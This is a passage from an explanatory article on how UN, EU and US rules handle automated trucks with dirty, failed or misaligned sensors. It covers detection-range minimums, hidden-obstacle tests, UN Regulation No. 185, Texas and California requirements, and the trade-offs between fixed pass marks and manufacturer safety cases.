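The minimum is the same for cars and trucks. It is based on braking at 5 m/s², the lowest deceleration that UN rules accept from a heavy vehicle's brakes. At 80 km/h and above, it leaves only about half a second for the system to react. At 65 mph the minimum is 99 m, which is 71 m less than the truck in the highway scene needs.

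Besides meeting the minimum, the system has to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it uses, and to slow down when its actual range or braking falls short. A truck that recognises a stopped car at 90 m and brakes at 3 m/s² would therefore have to stay below about 46 mph.

### Dirty, failed and misaligned sensors

Several general duties in the regulation apply to a muddy sensor. The system must check continuously for failures and loss of detection range. If environmental conditions shorten the range, it must compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver. The manufacturer must also document how the system stays safe when dust, water or ice affects it. The regulation covers misalignment mainly at installation, where the manufacturer must specify tolerances such as the permitted angle.

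One self-check the regulation gives as an example is confirming that the system has detected an object at its full declared range at least once since the vehicle started. This is more demanding than detecting something nearby, which a lidar can do even behind a badly scratched cover. But a lidar that passes at the start of a journey may be covered in mud an hour later, so the system also needs other checks.

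If a failure means the system can no longer meet the requirements, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to stop the vehicle, normally at least 10 seconds after the request and with braking of no more than 4 m/s². A truck that stays at 65 mph travels 290 m in those 10 seconds and another 105 m while braking, all with reduced sensing. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre can start at once, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe.

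Before approving a design, the authority has to simulate a fault in at least one unit and check how the system reacts. The regulation excludes simultaneous failures of several units from this check. To assess what would happen if one splash covered a lidar and the camera beside it, the authority has to rely mainly on the manufacturer's analysis.

### Tests with a hidden obstacle

One compulsory track test resembles the highway scene. The automated vehicle follows another vehicle, which swerves around a stationary obstacle and reveals it. The automated vehicle must then avoid a collision. The authority must run the test with a car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian dummy and a blocked lane, and with several obstacles in a row.

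The authority also chooses the speed and when the vehicle ahead swerves, which determine how hard the test is. At 60 km/h, a truck has to stay at least 40 m behind that vehicle. If the truck brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay, it stops within 36 m and avoids the obstacle even if the other vehicle swerves at the last moment. If it brakes at 3 m/s² after a 1-second delay, it needs 63 m, so it hits the obstacle unless the other vehicle swerves roughly 20 m before reaching it.

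The test measures how quickly the system reacts once the obstacle is in view, not whether it could have recognised the top half of a car earlier.

The numerical requirement for pedestrians covers only those who are "unobstructed". At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting such a pedestrian if they cross at no more than 5 km/h. If someone steps out from behind a van, the system only has to reduce the risk as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

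### Regulation No. 185 for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, including those that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the rules as adopted, but they were not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. If no more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose to wait.

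The regulation covers all sizes of truck. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to justify many of the numbers that Regulation No. 157 fixes. Authorities can still question that justification. Under the draft of a parallel global technical regulation, they could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

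According to proposed guidance, the regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or what the end state should be. Under the guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. The engineering organisation SAE proposed clarifying that vehicles leaving their operational design domain should aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not their design includes a human who can take over (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026)).

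The EU already had its own law for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The original version covered trucks on predefined routes between hubs, which is how most developers plan to use them on highways. The law combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept with prescribed tests. It allows vehicles without a driver, as Regulation No. 185 does, but specifies more of the testing, as Regulation No. 157 does.

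### Federal and state rules in the US

No US federal standard sets a detection range for self-driving trucks or specifies how they must respond to a dirty sensor. Federal trucking rules, written for human drivers, require trucks to slow down when rain, fog or dust reduces visibility, but they don't mention sensors. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect once vehicles are on the road, as it is doing with Tesla.

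The vote at WP.29 doesn't change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country decides whether to put all or part of the global technical regulation into national law. A country that can't do so must tell WP.29 why.

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies that operate automated vehicles commercially to hold a state authorisation, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Applicants certify, among other things, that each vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails (Texas DMV, 2026). *S.B. No. 2807* defines this as a stable and stopped condition that reduces risk. The certification covers stopping after a failure, but not how far a truck with a dirty lidar can see or how much it should slow down. The Texas DMV can act against an operator only if a vehicle's driving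 could cause serious bodily injury, according to a department handout.

California requires much more before a truck can carry freight without a driver. Until April 2026, it excluded automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Trucking Dive reports that developers must now complete 500,000 test miles in each of two phases and prepare a structured safety case that covers hardware, software and operations.

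If mud disabled a truck's forward lidar once every 100,000 miles, a million test miles would include only about 10 cases. Even if the truck responded correctly in all 10, that would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in such cases is below 26%.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes in more detail what a safety case should contain and calls for an independent assessment of it. Its topics include sensor contamination, calibration, fault detection, driving with reduced capability, and faults that defeat redundancy. A developer following it would have to explain how the truck detects mud on a lidar and why one splash can't disable the backup too. But UL 4600 sets no minimum detection range, so the developer still has to decide what range is enough.

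### Mud on a forward lidar

Suppose a truck is travelling at 65 mph on a dry road when mud covers its forward lidar. The cameras and radar can still recognise a stopped car at 120 m.

The 120 m range is more than the 99 m minimum that Regulation No. 157 sets for that speed. If the truck can brake at 5 m/s² after a 1-second delay, it can stop in about 113 m and may not have to slow down. If it can manage only 3 m/s², it has to slow to 54 mph. Whether the mud affects the truck's speed can therefore depend on the braking rate that the authority accepts. The truck's data recorder has to store requests for the driver to take over and minimum risk manoeuvres, but it doesn't have to store an event in which the truck only slows down.

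For a driverless truck, the duties and the evidence differ between the UN and US rules:

| Rules | Duty after the mud | Who checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185, once in force | Drive on safely or reach a mitigated risk condition | The approval authority, which assesses the safety case | Serious problems go to the authorities, not directly to the public |
| US federal rules | No duty specific to sensors | NHTSA, after a crash or suspected defect | Reports of certain crashes, and investigation files |
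| Texas | Reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails | The operator certifies this itself | No test results |
| California | Respond as the safety case describes | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | Crash reports, which the state has long published for self-driving cars |

The public may never hear about a truck washing its lidar or stopping safely on the shoulder under any of these rules. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed keeping its incident reporting for another three years and streamlining the requirements rather than broadening them.

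An unsafe stop could go unreported under Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE interprets the regulation as not requiring them to report a vehicle that reaches this condition in an unsafe place. For example, they might not have to report a truck that stopped in the only open lane of a construction zone.

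Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also require reports of degraded performance that creates an unreasonable risk or exceeds expected variation. This would probably cover a cleaning system that repeatedly failed in ordinary spray, but not a single muddy lidar that came clean after a wash.

### Fixed pass marks or safety cases?

Fixed pass marks let outsiders compare vehicles and identify clear failures. If a truck must recognise a motorcycle at 99 m and does so only at 80 m, it fails, whatever the manufacturer argues. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and every manufacturer must meet the same minimum.

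A pass mark applies only to the situation tested. The detection-range test in Regulation No. 157 doesn't require a dirty sensor or a half-hidden target, and a truck could meet the minimum in its table with a range far shorter than the distance many loaded trucks need to stop. Manufacturers can also tune a system to perform well in a known test. A fixed test for mud on a forward lidar would make little sense for a truck without that sensor.

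A safety case can cover such differences, as well as combinations of faults too numerous to test separately. AAMVA (2026), which represents US vehicle administrators, supported the global draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements for a similar reason, since it leaves the choice of technology to developers, who have to show that it works.

The weakness is that the manufacturer chooses both the argument and most of the evidence. Regulation No. 185 uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark, but proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would let each manufacturer explain how it applies that benchmark, with no single method preferred. One company could compare its truck with a driver who slows down as soon as the windscreen gets dirty, and another with a driver who waits to see if the wipers clear it. An auditor can question either choice but has no common numerical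 standard for judging them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA regards the new rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer declares a detection range and a test laboratory measures whether the vehicle achieves it. In a safety case, the manufacturer could likewise declare the range at which the vehicle detects a half-hidden car when its own forward lidar is covered. The laboratory could check this by parking a vehicle in front of a dummy car to hide part of it and covering the lidar with mud.
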